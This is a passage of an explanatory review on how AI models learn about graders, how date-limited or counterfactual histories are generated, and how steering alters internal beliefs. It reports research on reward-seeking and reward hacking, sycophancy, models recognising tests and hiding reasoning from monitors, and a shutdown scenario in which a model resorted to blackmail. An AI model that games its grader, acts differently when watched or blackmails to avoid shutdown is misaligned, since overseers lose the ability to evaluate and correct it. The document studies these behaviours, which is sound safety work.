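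The Price equation from evolutionary biology is a simple version of the idea. It relates the spread of a trait to how strongly the trait is associated with success. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10 of 100 attempts, and those 10 receive an average reward of 0.8 while the other 90 average 0.5. If a round of training reweighted attempts in proportion to their reward, the share that include this reasoning would rise from 10% to 8 / (8 + 45), or about 15%.

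A trait can spread in this way even if it doesn't increase reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated traits that tended to accompany good answers, and the equation closely matched their rise. Traits that tended to accompany bad answers declined. A trait that never appeared in any attempt could not spread, which also follows from Korbak and colleagues' formula, since zero multiplied by any reward is still zero. This offers little protection against reward-seeking, because capable models already know what graders are, and Højmark and colleagues expect them to discover reward-seeking more easily as they understand their own situation better.

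Varied training may favour reward-seeking. A trick that works on one type of programming problem earns reward only there, while working out what the grader rewards can help on almost any task. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model. Enough variety in the training tasks could make reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end, however rare it was at the start. This is still a hypothesis about real models. If it holds for them, the variety that developers normally add to make good behaviour generalise could also promote reward-seeking.

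### Is the assistant still a character?

Some researchers think that even heavily trained assistants are best understood as predictive models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its main training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, talking to an AI assistant is roughly like talking to a character in a story the model is writing.

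Marks and colleagues draw on evidence from behaviour, from how training generalises and from models' internal states. For example, assistants sometimes express frustration with a difficult task, although nobody explicitly trained them to. The view may also explain a surprising result from 2025, in which models trained to write insecure code began to give malicious advice and to assert that humans should be enslaved. On this view, a malicious character would write insecure code, so training a model to write it makes the model more likely to act like that character in other ways.

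Good behaviour can generalise too. In the earlier experiments by Tice and colleagues, examples of well-behaved AIs made models choose better actions even in kinds of situation the examples did not cover. Marks and colleagues recommend adding such examples to training data.

Other results are harder to explain by character alone. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models learned to cheat without becoming seriously misaligned in other ways, although one might expect a cheating character to misbehave more widely. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) considers the character view among seven explanations of why unwanted traits survive in Google's Gemini after developers filter out examples that display them. For two of the traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, the main cause was that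 Gemini had learned from another model's answers. Replacing that teacher on a small set of prompts removed the traits, but deleting the same prompts did not.

Reward-seeking and the character view may also be compatible. Suppose training selects one character to do every task, and 1 in 10,000 of the available characters aims at reward. That character succeeds at 90% of tasks and the others at 60%. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the reward-seeker by 1.5, so after 23 successes on independent tasks it is slightly more likely than all the others together. A long record of high scores is evidence of a character who was trying to score well, just as exceptional chess is evidence that the player is a computer.

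Hubinger and colleagues' plan faces a further difficulty even if the character view is entirely right. The selected character is an AI, but the plan needs the model to predict human authors. Developers would have to get the model to drop the Assistant character without its assistant training affecting the predictions. Højmark and colleagues' method could help test whether this is possible. Researchers could give a late version of o3 new beliefs about which coding style a grader prefers, then ask it to continue a program by a human author who clearly uses the other style. If the model switched to the grader's preferred style, a prompt about human researchers would not be enough to recover the original predictor.

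### Asking for an ideal evaluator

Developers could instead accept that training teaches a model about its evaluators, and use what it learns. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, label each training example with a description of whoever judged or wrote it. After training, they ask the model for an answer that would suit an ideal evaluator. This puts the condition in the prompt, where people can see and change it, instead of leaving it implicit in the weights. For ELK, the hope is that a model that has learned to simulate many flawed evaluators can also simulate one who makes no mistakes.

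Their first experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on political answers written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each training prompt named the viewpoint, and the test prompts asked for an unbiased answer. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the model's answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, although it refused more often. The labels therefore only partly prevented the biased examples from making the model less even-handed.

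The second experiment used reinforcement learning to test whether labels could reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. A small Qwen model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. If the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of s for agreeing, where s represented how easily the evaluator could be misled. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the label gave its value. At test time, the label described an evaluator with s = 0, who could not be misled.

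| Training | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine runs. In six, the model learned to use the label, while in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as the original model.

The test was also easier than ELK. Whenever s was below 1, honesty earned more than agreement, so the model had seen many labels for which correcting the user was the right response. It only had to extend that pattern to a stricter evaluator. If the values of s were evenly spread, the model without labels is a weak comparison, because honesty and agreement would have earned it the same on average when the user was wrong.

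On questions that nobody can check, no label in the training data would reliably mark honest answers. A model asked to satisfy an ideal evaluator might simulate the best-informed person it can imagine, as the human simulator did in the vault. A reward-seeking model might also ignore the label and try to please the grader it believes is really there. Højmark and colleagues saw something similar when they described a grader's preferences in a prompt. Some models treated the description as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

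## Can a model generate histories that did not happen?

Another route to a world without powerful AIs is to start in the past and ask how events would have gone had one thing been different, for example if nobody had invented the transistor. Economic historians such as Robert Fogel have used questions like this to work out what caused what. There are four main ways to put one to a language model:

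- train a model only on text from before a certain date and let it continue from there;
- tell a modern model to ignore everything it knows about later events;
- describe a changed past in the prompt;
- have a model write a text again after one change, with the same random choices as before.

Models with an early training cut-off come closest to real ignorance of later events, but they are weak, and they write forecasts. The other three methods leave knowledge of later events in the model. None of the four methods yet produces a history in which only the chosen event and its effects differ from what happened.

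### Models that stop at a date

The simplest way to keep later events out of a model is never to train on them. Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) did this in *Time Machine GPT* with a series of small models with cut-off years from 2011 to 2022. Earlier researchers had further trained existing models on old text, but those models had already been trained on later text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which applies the approach to Polish text from before 1918, lists several later projects. One of them, ChronoGPT, has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so economists can test forecasts on models whose training data could not have included the outcome.

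Since 2025, researchers have built larger models with much earlier cut-offs. The University of Zurich's Ranke-4B has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens, and its versions have cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) compares a modern model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot un-know the war that followed. The largest model of this kind in spring 2026 was Talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026).

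Luo and colleagues also compared five history models by asking each one about the same 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025, all of which a modern model could identify. Correct answers about events before a model's cut-off show that it learned some history, while correct answers about later events show that later text got into its training data. In the table, an answer is correct if it adds true information about the event, even if the year is wrong.

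| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Earlier events correct | Later events correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.3 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The low figures in the last column are partly due to weak memory. A model that can describe only 1% of the events it should have learned would reveal very little even if its training data contained many leaks.

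The few leaks that occur can involve the most important events. Levine and colleagues report that Talkie has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and that a smaller version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he signed. If Talkie continued from 1930 and described a world war, the description might come from leaked text instead of a prediction. Such leaks come from wrong dates in library catalogues and from introductions that editors added to old books. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a series that began before 1913. The catalogue listed the series under its first year, so later volumes passed the filter.

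Modern material can also leak into a history model when it is taught to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to grade Talkie's answers and to write practice conversations with it, and after this training the smaller version of Talkie answered in numbered lists like those in web articles. Luo and colleagues avoided modern wording by building every practice answer from the words of a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

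### What a history model can do

Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation as Talkie, but on web text. Talkie did worse on average, but about as well on basic language and number tasks. About half of the difference disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Scanning errors probably explain part of the rest. For the same amount of computation, a model trained on machine transcriptions of old texts performs 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raises this to about 70%.

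A model with no knowledge of digital computers can also learn a little programming from examples in its prompt. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Each of its correct programs was a single line or a small edit to an example. Levine and colleagues estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text are available, which they think is enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than the leading models of 2026.

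*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer as someone from a particular time and place would. Its 866 questions draw on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. One asks how a 1922 book by the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have described Thomas Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India. Basu credited Indians, while a colonial government report of 1882 credited Macaulay. One version of the test measured whether a model assigned the real answer a higher probability than the false ones. Talkie did so on 25% of questions like the one about Basu, and its web-trained twin did so on 14%. When the models wrote their own answers, however, commercial models did better than those trained only on historical text, and no model was fully persuasive.

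These models also reflect an incomplete record of the past. Books from Harvard's library make up almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training data. A history generated by such a model would describe the world as it appears in English books that survived and were digitised.

### A forecast is not a counterfactual

A 1913 model that continues from the end of its training data would write one of the histories that looked possible in 1913. A researcher could also add a news report that Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo in 1914. Nothing in the training data contradicts this report, so the model has no basis for treating it as a mistake or a story. This is an advantage over a modern model, whose training data covers the assassination.

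But the result would still be an observation conditional, not a counterfactual, because a 1913 model has no information about which later events to keep. The earthquake that destroyed much of Tokyo in 1923 would have happened with or without a world war, yet the model could include it only by luck. To write a true counterfactual, a model needs information about what really happened and has to work out which parts of it depended on the event that changed.

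For someone who only wants a world without powerful AIs, a forecast may be good enough. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if a model is trained only on old data, the minimum probability of a hidden hostile AI in its predictions is the probability that one existed when the data ends. In 1930 that probability was practically zero. But the model would have much less to learn from, and researchers in a predicted 1940 would know nothing about controlling AI. A cut-off in the 2010s would be a compromise, but among the models with recent yearly cut-offs that Luo and colleagues mention, the largest has only 4 billion parameters.

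When a language model generates a long history, its input includes the text it has already written. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a capable predictor might identify this text as its own. It would then be predicting itself, so whatever it wrote next would be a correct prediction. They expect developers to solve this problem anyway, because it would also make a model useless for ordinary work.

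### Telling a model to forget

Training a new model for every date is expensive, so many researchers have tried to get the same effect with an instruction such as "use only knowledge available before 2019". Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested this on three models, with three kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
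| Facts that have changed | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| Words that have changed meaning | What does "TikTok" mean, as of 2010? | 70.0% |
| Effects of a later event | As of 2018, in which year will Tokyo hold the Olympics? | 19.2% |

In the Olympics example, the right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 could have known that a pandemic would delay the Games until 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so to answer correctly a model has to identify that the 2021 date depends on an event it is supposed to ignore. Models trained to reason before answering did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%, compared with less than 21% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

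These rates may overstate how well the instruction works. Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the instruction made a model change its answer, and the questions about facts and about effects had only two possible answers.

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved the results by prompting the model to restate its cut-off date and to recall relevant facts from before that date, with their years, before answering. Together, these two additions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions about effects from 51% to 66%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered it to 25%, perhaps because the extra reasoning brought up later events. These figures are not comparable with Gao and colleagues' results, partly because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cut-off.

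They also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 named events had ever happened, with cut-offs from zero to nine years before each event. The basic instruction succeeded 72% of the time and the improved prompt 90%. But the right answer was "no" under every cut-off, so a model that denied any event whenever the prompt gave a cut-off date would have had a perfect score.

A stricter test is whether a model told to forget performs like one that never knew. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions were resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 and scored their forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome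 (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). If the instruction worked, the models would be equally accurate on both sets.

The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on questions whose outcomes they could have read about. It worked best for business questions, where it removed 91%, and worst for politics and international affairs, where it removed 33%. Counterfactual histories would mostly be about political and international events, which receive heavy coverage, and knowledge of them is probably harder to suppress.

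Human forecasters found the older and newer questions about equally hard, so the older ones were probably not just easier. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions about the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had an average score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, had 0.204 (lower is better). The two models were about equally good on questions whose outcomes neither could have seen.

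The models' written reasoning gave almost no sign of the problem. When told to reason step by step under the cut-off, the three models trained for reasoning kept to it in 98.8% of their written explanations, but they benefited more from hidden knowledge than the other six did. This may be because their training rewarded both correct answers and acceptable-looking reasoning. Reasoning models did better in Gao and colleagues' study, but that study measured something different. A model that reasons well can work out which answer a person in 2018 would have given, but it may still be unable to estimate probabilities without using what it knows.

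An instruction to forget also assumes that the model can identify when it learned things, and models do this poorly. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates training cut-offs from models' answers about dated events. For Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic gave a cut-off of August 2023 and the benchmark detected changes in April and August 2023, but the model's own answer was 2021. Gao and colleagues suggest that models fail to forget partly because dates are missing from the training data.

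### Describing a past that did not happen

A prompt could instead state the change directly. Suppose someone gives a modern predictor a newspaper report, dated January 1969, that Hubert Humphrey has just become president of the United States. In reality Richard Nixon won the 1968 election. The predictor could explain the report in several ways, each with a different continuation:

- As an error, it would probably lead to a correction in the next day's paper.
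- As fiction, it would lead to whatever makes a good story.
- As deception, it would lead to more false reports that serve the forger's purpose.
- As news from a world where Humphrey won, it would lead to the likely results of his presidency.

Only the last is the history the person wanted, and a predictor is unlikely to choose it. Its training data includes thousands of texts in which Nixon won. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a million to all of them being wrong and Humphrey having won, and one in a thousand to a report like this coming from a novel. Fiction is then a thousand times more likely than a Humphrey victory. More reports of Humphrey's presidency would not help much if they could all come from the same novel. Hubinger and colleagues add a more dangerous explanation, that a superintelligent AI has manipulated the past.

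A model can also follow the premise because someone asked it to, as most assistants would. It then has to combine the premise correctly with everything else it has learned. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) studies whether models can do this, partly in a simple artificial setting where the premise changes one link between two facts and the question requires two steps. A comparable question is which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if it were in Rome. To answer "Italy", a model has to override the fact that the tower is in Paris and use the fact that Rome is in Italy.

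The tested models failed in two ways. Some ignored the premise, which here would mean answering "France". Others relied so heavily on the premise that they did not use the remembered facts they still needed. Both failures persisted with different prompts and after further training, which taught the models shortcuts or damaged their existing knowledge. Including counterfactual examples in the main training improved this kind of reasoning but could make the models worse at factual questions.

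*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) reviews similar findings from longer chains of reasoning. Models do worse when a premise contradicts their stored knowledge, and larger models often fall back on that knowledge, although this depends on how coherent and reliable the source of the premise seems. The 2025 tests predate the strongest models of 2026, which may handle a single changed fact much better. A changed election is harder because it alters thousands of later facts that nobody can list in advance.

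### The same dice, a different text

Regenerating a text with one change and the same random draws is the only one of the four methods that gives a strict counterfactual. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a separate step picks one at random. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) treat the random draws as background conditions, which they hold fixed while changing the model to see what the text would have been.

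To do this they write the random choice as a contest. Each word w has a score

ln p(w) + u(w)

and the word with the highest score wins. Here p(w) is the word's probability and u(w) is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which one can produce as −ln(−ln r) from a number r chosen evenly between 0 and 1. With this kind of random number, each word wins exactly as often as its probability says.

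A hypothetical model can complete "The Louvre is in" with only three words: Paris (70%), Rome (20%) and London (10%). An edited version swaps the probabilities of Paris and Rome. The same random numbers give the following scores.

| Word | Random number | Original score | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | −0.36 + 0.50 = 0.14 | −1.61 + 0.50 = −1.11 |
| Rome | 0.90 | −1.61 + 0.90 = −0.71 | −0.36 + 0.90 = 0.54 |
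| London | 1.20 | −2.30 + 1.20 = −1.10 | −2.30 + 1.20 = −1.10 |

The original model wrote "Paris", and with the same random numbers the edited model would have written "Rome". If the random number for "Paris" had been 2.50, both models would have written "Paris".

People usually have the finished text but not the random numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore draw random numbers from among those that would have produced the observed words, and apply them to the edited model. If the original word was "Paris", the edited model writes "Rome" in 67% of such draws, "Paris" in 29% and "London" in 5%. Without this restriction on the random numbers, the figures are 70%, 20% and 10%. The counterfactual keeps "Paris" more often because the original choice of "Paris" suggests that its random number was high.

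These percentages also depend on how the program makes the random choice. Suppose it instead divides a line from 0 to 1 into sections for Paris, Rome and London, in proportion to their probabilities, and picks the word whose section contains a single random number. The models' probabilities stay the same, but the counterfactual for "Paris" becomes 71% Rome, 29% Paris and 0% London. No experiment on the models' outputs could show which answer is right. Ravfogel and colleagues chose the Gumbel version because it matches an established theory of how people choose between options.

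They tried the method on GPT2-XL, an older model, after an edit meant to move the Louvre to Rome. Of 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome in their counterfactual versions, and the rest still said Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the Louvre's founder changed from a Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108.

This is a counterfactual about a text, because it holds fixed the random numbers used to generate the text, not the state of the world. The pope probably appears because texts about old buildings in Rome often mention popes. The procedure doesn't trace how a museum would have come to stand there. Each random number is also tied to a position in the text. In a generated history, the fortieth word might decide whether a general wins a battle. If the changed version is one word longer by then, the random number that decided the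 battle might now choose between "the" and "a". Holding chance events in the world fixed would require a separate random number for the battle, tied to that event wherever the text mentions it.

### What dates in the training data would add

Most training text has no reliable date. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding the date and web address to every document, at varying points in the text. The model could then learn what people knew at each date, and people could ask it for an article from a particular newspaper on a particular day. This would make some of the unwanted readings less likely, since a novel does not normally appear at a newspaper's web address.

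In an informal test, Hubinger and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were genuine. The model used dates poorly. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, and it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 but accepted the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

The labels work only if the model learns to rely on them. Hubinger and colleagues think developers should never use a false date in training, though they could still put one in a prompt afterwards. The catalogue errors that let the Civil Rights Act into a 1913 model show how hard it would be to keep false dates out of training. If one label in a thousand were wrong, a model could reasonably treat any report less likely than that as mislabelled.

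Developers could also train a model on documents in the order they appeared, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. Saving a copy at the end of each year would produce date-limited models from one training run. Training in this order would also teach forecasting, but mostly over short periods. A model trained on newspapers in order gets constant practice at predicting the next day's paper but hardly any at predicting one from 25 years later.

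Neither change would show the model what would have happened if an event had gone differently. Even well-dated text records only what did happen, so the model has to infer the alternative from similar events elsewhere, such as other elections or wars.

### How could anyone check the result?

Researchers can test parts of a counterfactual history, even though there is no real version to compare it with. One approach uses real events that the model doesn't know about. Researchers could tell a 1913 model about the assassination in Sarajevo, ask what follows, and compare its answer with what happened. To the model, the assassination is no different from an invented premise. Luo and colleagues propose a similar method, in which researchers describe "future" events to a history model and study its response. With hundreds of such events, researchers could measure whether telling the model about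 an event makes its forecasts of the consequences more accurate.

The test requires a model whose training data contains no leaked information about the war, since a model that had read about the war would also pass. The jump that Li and colleagues found could help detect such leaks. If a model's histories match real events closely up to the end of its training data and much less closely just afterwards, it was remembering. The test would also cover only premises that came true, and a model might do well on those but badly on stranger ones, such as a world without transistors.

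Events that do not depend on human decisions provide a different check for a modern model, because they should appear unchanged in any history that branches off shortly before them. If Humphrey had won in 1968, Mount St Helens would still have erupted in 1980 and solar eclipses would have occurred on the same dates. A model that omits these events excludes too much of real history, while one that repeats the Watergate scandal, which grew out of Nixon's re-election campaign, excludes too little.

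Readers can judge whether a history is plausible, but plausibility is weak evidence that it is right. Underwood and colleagues had an AI judge compare models' answers with real passages from the period and with wrong answers of varying quality, because people are better at comparing two texts than at rating one alone. They found that reasoning models could usually tell that their own poor answers were worse than the real ones. A model could therefore write many histories and discard the least convincing. That would improve the style and remove obvious anachronisms, but an evaluator who prefers a plausible story to a true one would make the same mistake as the people watching the vault's camera.

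Researchers can fully determine what would have happened only in worlds they have built themselves. They could simulate a small economy with a fixed set of random events, have a program write news reports about it, and train a model on those reports. They could then change one decision, rerun the simulation with the same random events, and compare the outcome with the model's account of the changed history. This would show whether a model can learn from a single recorded history which events depend on which others.

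## Can a model's beliefs about the world be changed from inside?

A prompt or a training cut-off changes what a model reads, and the model has to work out what follows. An intervention sets one belief inside the model directly, and the model then computes the effects. Researchers have done this very accurately in a small network that plays a board game. In large language models, they can swap or remove single concepts while the model runs, and they can train models to accept and defend false claims, as long as the claims are plausible. These changes often affect only part of a model's behavior.

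### Changing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on millions of random legal games. Each game was a list of moves, such as "F5, D6, C3", and the network learned to predict which moves would be legal next without being shown a board or the rules.

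They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white, and the best probes misread only 1.7% of squares. To test whether the network used this internal board, they chose a square, adjusted the activations until the probe read a different state there, and let the network continue. If the network used the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered one. They counted an error for each legal move missing from its top predictions and each illegal move among them. Without the adjustment, the network averaged 2.68 errors, because it was still predicting for the original board, and with the adjustment it averaged 0.12.

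The method also worked on boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. Nobody could have set up such a board with a prompt, but an intervention can still set its squares.

Linear probes had done badly on this network when they were trained to label discs black or white. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, so a black disc's label changes every turn. Linear probes worked when the labels were "mine" and "theirs", and the researchers could change a disc's owner in the network's representation by adding a fixed vector to the activations.

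The conditions for these experiments were unusually good because anyone can compute the true board from the moves, so the researchers had a correct label for every square in every position. Nobody has a comparable set of labels for a language model's picture of the world.

### Steering

Adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs is called steering:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, v is a direction that stands for a concept, and α sets how much of v we add to h. Suppose a layer has only two activations, h = (2, 1), and the direction for "French" is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The amount of "French" in h is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. With α = 3, the activations become (3.8, 3.4) and the amount rises to 5. With α = −2, they become (0.8, −0.6) and the amount falls to 0. Researchers call this last operation ablation. It removes the concept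 from h and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

A common way to find v is to take the average activations on texts that involve the concept and subtract the average on texts that don't. The simplest probes use the same subtraction, so the same direction can be used to read or write a concept. Steering also has the same weakness as these probes, since it changes whatever else differed between the two sets of texts.

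### The J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found directions in a different way, without contrasting texts. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives one direction for every token in a model's vocabulary. At each layer they measure how a tiny change in the activations would change the activations at the last layer, for the current word and all later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

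J = average of (change at the last layer ÷ change at this layer)

The model's final step turns its last activations into a score for each token. Applying J and then this step to a middle layer's activations gives a ranked list of words that those activations generally make the model more likely to say, whether or not it is about to say them. The averaging removes the effects of any one context.

For example, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The list in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then exchanged "spider" for "ant". If a layer's activations were (5, 1, 7), with the first number for "spider" and the second for "ant", the exchange would give (1, 5, 7). Real directions overlap, so the researchers first had to solve for how much of each one was present.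 After the exchange, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken concept for another produced an answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The direction for "spider" might have contained a little of "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly instead of a step towards it. But swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests the model was reasoning from the concept.

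A belief should also inform many different conclusions. Gurnee and colleagues made the same exchange, such as France for China, in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. The right new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when they doubled the strength. Exchanges worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures came where the original concept had barely appeared on the lens before the exchange, so the model may have been representing it in a form the lens doesn't capture.

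### What the swap leaves alone

In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a question about the passage.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
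| Does a passage with a French sentence inserted switch languages? | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. The exchange changed what the model reported and what it inferred from the report, but not what it relied on to write Spanish or to notice a French sentence. Someone who questioned the altered model would conclude that it believed the passage was French, and would wrongly predict how it would continue writing.

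Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that the lens captures the J-space. They define it as whatever can be built from a small number of the token directions, usually at most 25. For a typical concept, it holds 6 to 7% of the variation in the activations. When the model had to name something it was thinking of, exchanging only this part put the new concept among its top five answers in 59% of trials. Exchanging the other 93% or so did this in only 5%. This is encouraging for ELK because it narrows down where to look for what a model could report. But an intervention on the J-space alone leaves most of a concept's representation unchanged.

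The lens is also limited to concepts with a single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. An exchange can replace a spider with an ant, but it can't add the claim that spiders have six legs.

Removing a concept from the activations can still take it out of a model's reasoning in a way that an instruction can't. When the researchers asked models to copy an unrelated sentence while ignoring a concept, the concept appeared on the lens more often than when nobody had mentioned it. When they told models more bluntly not to think about it, the concept appeared in nearly every trial, and in Sonnet 4.5 the word "damn" appeared in 82% of trials. Asking a model to disregard something may therefore be a poor way to stop the model from reasoning about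 it.

A model might detect tampering with its activations. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that they might have implanted a thought, and added the direction for a concept, such as "lightning", to its activations while it read the question. The model named the right concept in most trials. But the answers they looked at already began with a claim to have detected something, so this doesn't show that a model would report tampering unprompted.

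### The belief "I am being tested"

Developers test how models behave under temptation by putting them in invented situations. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use, so developers want to see what it does when it believes the situation is real. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) included experiments that suppress the model's internal representations of being tested, and Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A model's belief that it is being tested has received more attention than any other belief from people trying to change beliefs inside deployed models.

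Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of test cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

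A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and without acting any differently. Anthropic has tried to count only the cases where awareness of a test is connected to a concrete choice, using an AI investigator that can examine the model's internals. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts were scored as such cases, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about the size or direction of the effect on those choices.

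Models also seem able to tell tests from ordinary work. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that descriptions from natural language autoencoders showed a model recognising a test in 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

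### Taking the suspicion away

Gurnee and colleagues tested the effect directly, using a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. While the model read the emails, before it had written anything, the J-lens listed words such as "leverage", "survival" and "threat", as well as "fake" and "fictional".

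The researchers picked 28 words and word fragments that indicate an artificial situation, including "scenario", "mock" and "benchmark", and removed their directions at every word of the text and throughout the middle layers. The suspicious details were still in the emails, so if the intervention had suppressed the belief at only one point, the model could have inferred it again at the next. An intervention therefore has to keep blocking the inference from the evidence to the belief.

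Across six versions of the scenario, the alteration reduced the share of answers that called the situation a test from 71% to 3%. The unaltered model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and the altered one did so in 13, or 7%. In most of its other runs, the altered model still refused, reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever happens to it. Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, but not the deciding one in most runs.

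Removing the thought that a situation is fake doesn't necessarily make a model believe it is real, since the model may then have no view. The 28 directions also include those for "fake" and fragments of "false" and "hypothetical", which a model needs for other purposes, such as judging whether an email is genuine. The experiment compares the altered model with the unaltered one, so it can't separate the effect of losing the suspicion from the effect of losing the ordinary use of those words. A comparison with 28 unrelated words would help.

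Steering has had side effects in other experiments. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the relevant part of Anthropic's system card, reports that when Anthropic suppressed test-awareness in Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with harmful requests, while deception and power-seeking changed little. In the later Opus 4.7, deception increased by more than it had in earlier models. The summary also describes a comparison of six steering conditions, in which higher awareness tended to go with worse behaviour. If suspicion only made the model more careful, one would expect the opposite. This suggests that the steering changed more than the model's suspicion, but six conditions are too few to say much.

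### When suspicion makes a model worse

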